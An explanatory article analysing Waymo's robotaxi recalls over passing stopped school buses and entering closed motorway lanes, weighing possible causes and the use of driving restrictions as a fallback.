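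The query was still open on 20 November, when The Straits Times published *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate.

Neither side's figure shows whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if they had become much rarer. Outsiders can't calculate a rate because NHTSA's total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). In Austin, at least 14 of the 24 violations known by mid-January came before the fix was complete. The post-fix majority that NHTSA counted must therefore include later incidents,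 incidents in other cities or incidents that Waymo reported itself.

Waymo's figure counts citations, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus and a police officer to review the video. The months since March also include the summer holidays. A more useful figure would be violations per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, before and after 17 November.

### Four possible explanations

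Waymo's recall report states that Waymo released the fix after "successful validation", but it does not name the tests or the pass mark. It also gives no test results for the August release. The first three explanations in the table could apply to either version, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scenarios | No test included a stopped school bus that the car might seem to be blocking | The list of test scenarios has none, and the August software fails when engineers add one |
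| Wrong pass criterion | The car passed the bus in a test, but the test counted only collisions or tolerated a few violations | Stored results show the violation next to a passing score |
| Simulation error | The car waited in simulation but not on the road | The August software waits when engineers replay a real incident in the simulator |
| A different cause after the fix | The fix cured the original fault, and other faults led to the later violations | Records from the later incidents show no attempt to make way for the bus |

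The fourth explanation has the most public evidence behind it. In the January case, the car moved because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, and Waymo's description of the original fault does not cover that kind of error. A simulation in which remote agents always answered correctly would have missed this failure. The NTSB is still investigating, and one case cannot explain all the others.

Some of the earlier violations may also have had another cause. Koopman argues that Waymo's account does not fit many of the videos, in which the cars never visibly slowed down or stopped. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo first said that the car in the Atlanta incident could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. After the fix, the company worked with the Austin district to collect data on different light patterns, which suggests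 that it suspected a problem recognising the signals.

Atlanta's records could provide another test. Its schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, a period that begins three months before the faulty release of 20 August. If any of the nine happened before that date, the release cannot have been the only cause.

NHTSA may already have the evidence to choose between these explanations. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo for every relevant test and simulation, including the measures, criteria and results. It also asked for an explanation of the software's decisions in each incident, video of any remote assistance, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The answers were due on 20 January 2026, but Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep them confidential.

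### Restricting where the cars drive

A company that discovers a fault in software already on the road needs a fallback for the whole fleet. It can go back to an older version that does not have the fault, or keep the current version and stop driving in the situations that the software handles badly. Waymo had traced the school-bus fault to its August software release, but it kept that release on the road while it prepared and distributed the fix.

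The expected number of incidents is

$$\sum_s n_s\,p_s,$$

where $n_s$ is the number of times the fleet encounters situation $s$ and $p_s$ is the probability that it handles the situation badly. A software fix lowers $p_s$, but if failures are rare, the company needs thousands of encounters to confirm that. An operating restriction lowers $n_s$ and can take effect the same day, before anyone understands the fault.

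Waymo used this fallback for flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the company restricted its service that day with weather-related controls and map changes. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reported that the permanent remedy was still in development.

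Waymo's experience on motorways shows how hard it is to decide when to lift a driving restriction. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted motorway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to motorways on 25 June.

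The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when eight cars entered closed motorway lanes, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo narrowed its area of operation on 6 November, but three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's cars from the state's motorways, and the company stopped driving on motorways throughout the United States. It filed a new recall over closed motorway lanes on 19 November, before the remedy was finished.

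Lifting a restriction is itself a release decision. Waymo returned its cars to motorways twice, and both times they entered closed lanes again. A restriction also has to cover the places where the fault occurs. Maps can exclude construction that the company knows about, but not a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. Stopping all motorway driving covers both, but it restricts the service more and sends trips onto city streets, which have more pedestrians and cyclists.

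School buses would have been easier to avoid because they run at known times. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was solved. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused. The restriction would have taken the cars off Austin's roads for just over eight hours each school day and prevented the 12 January incident, which happened at about 7:55 a.m.

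Koopman suggests several narrower restrictions, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops around the times buses are due, or treating every stopped school bus as if its signals were active. Under the second rule, a car would sometimes wait behind an empty parked bus, but it would not need a remote agent to check the lights, as long as it recognised the vehicle as a school bus.
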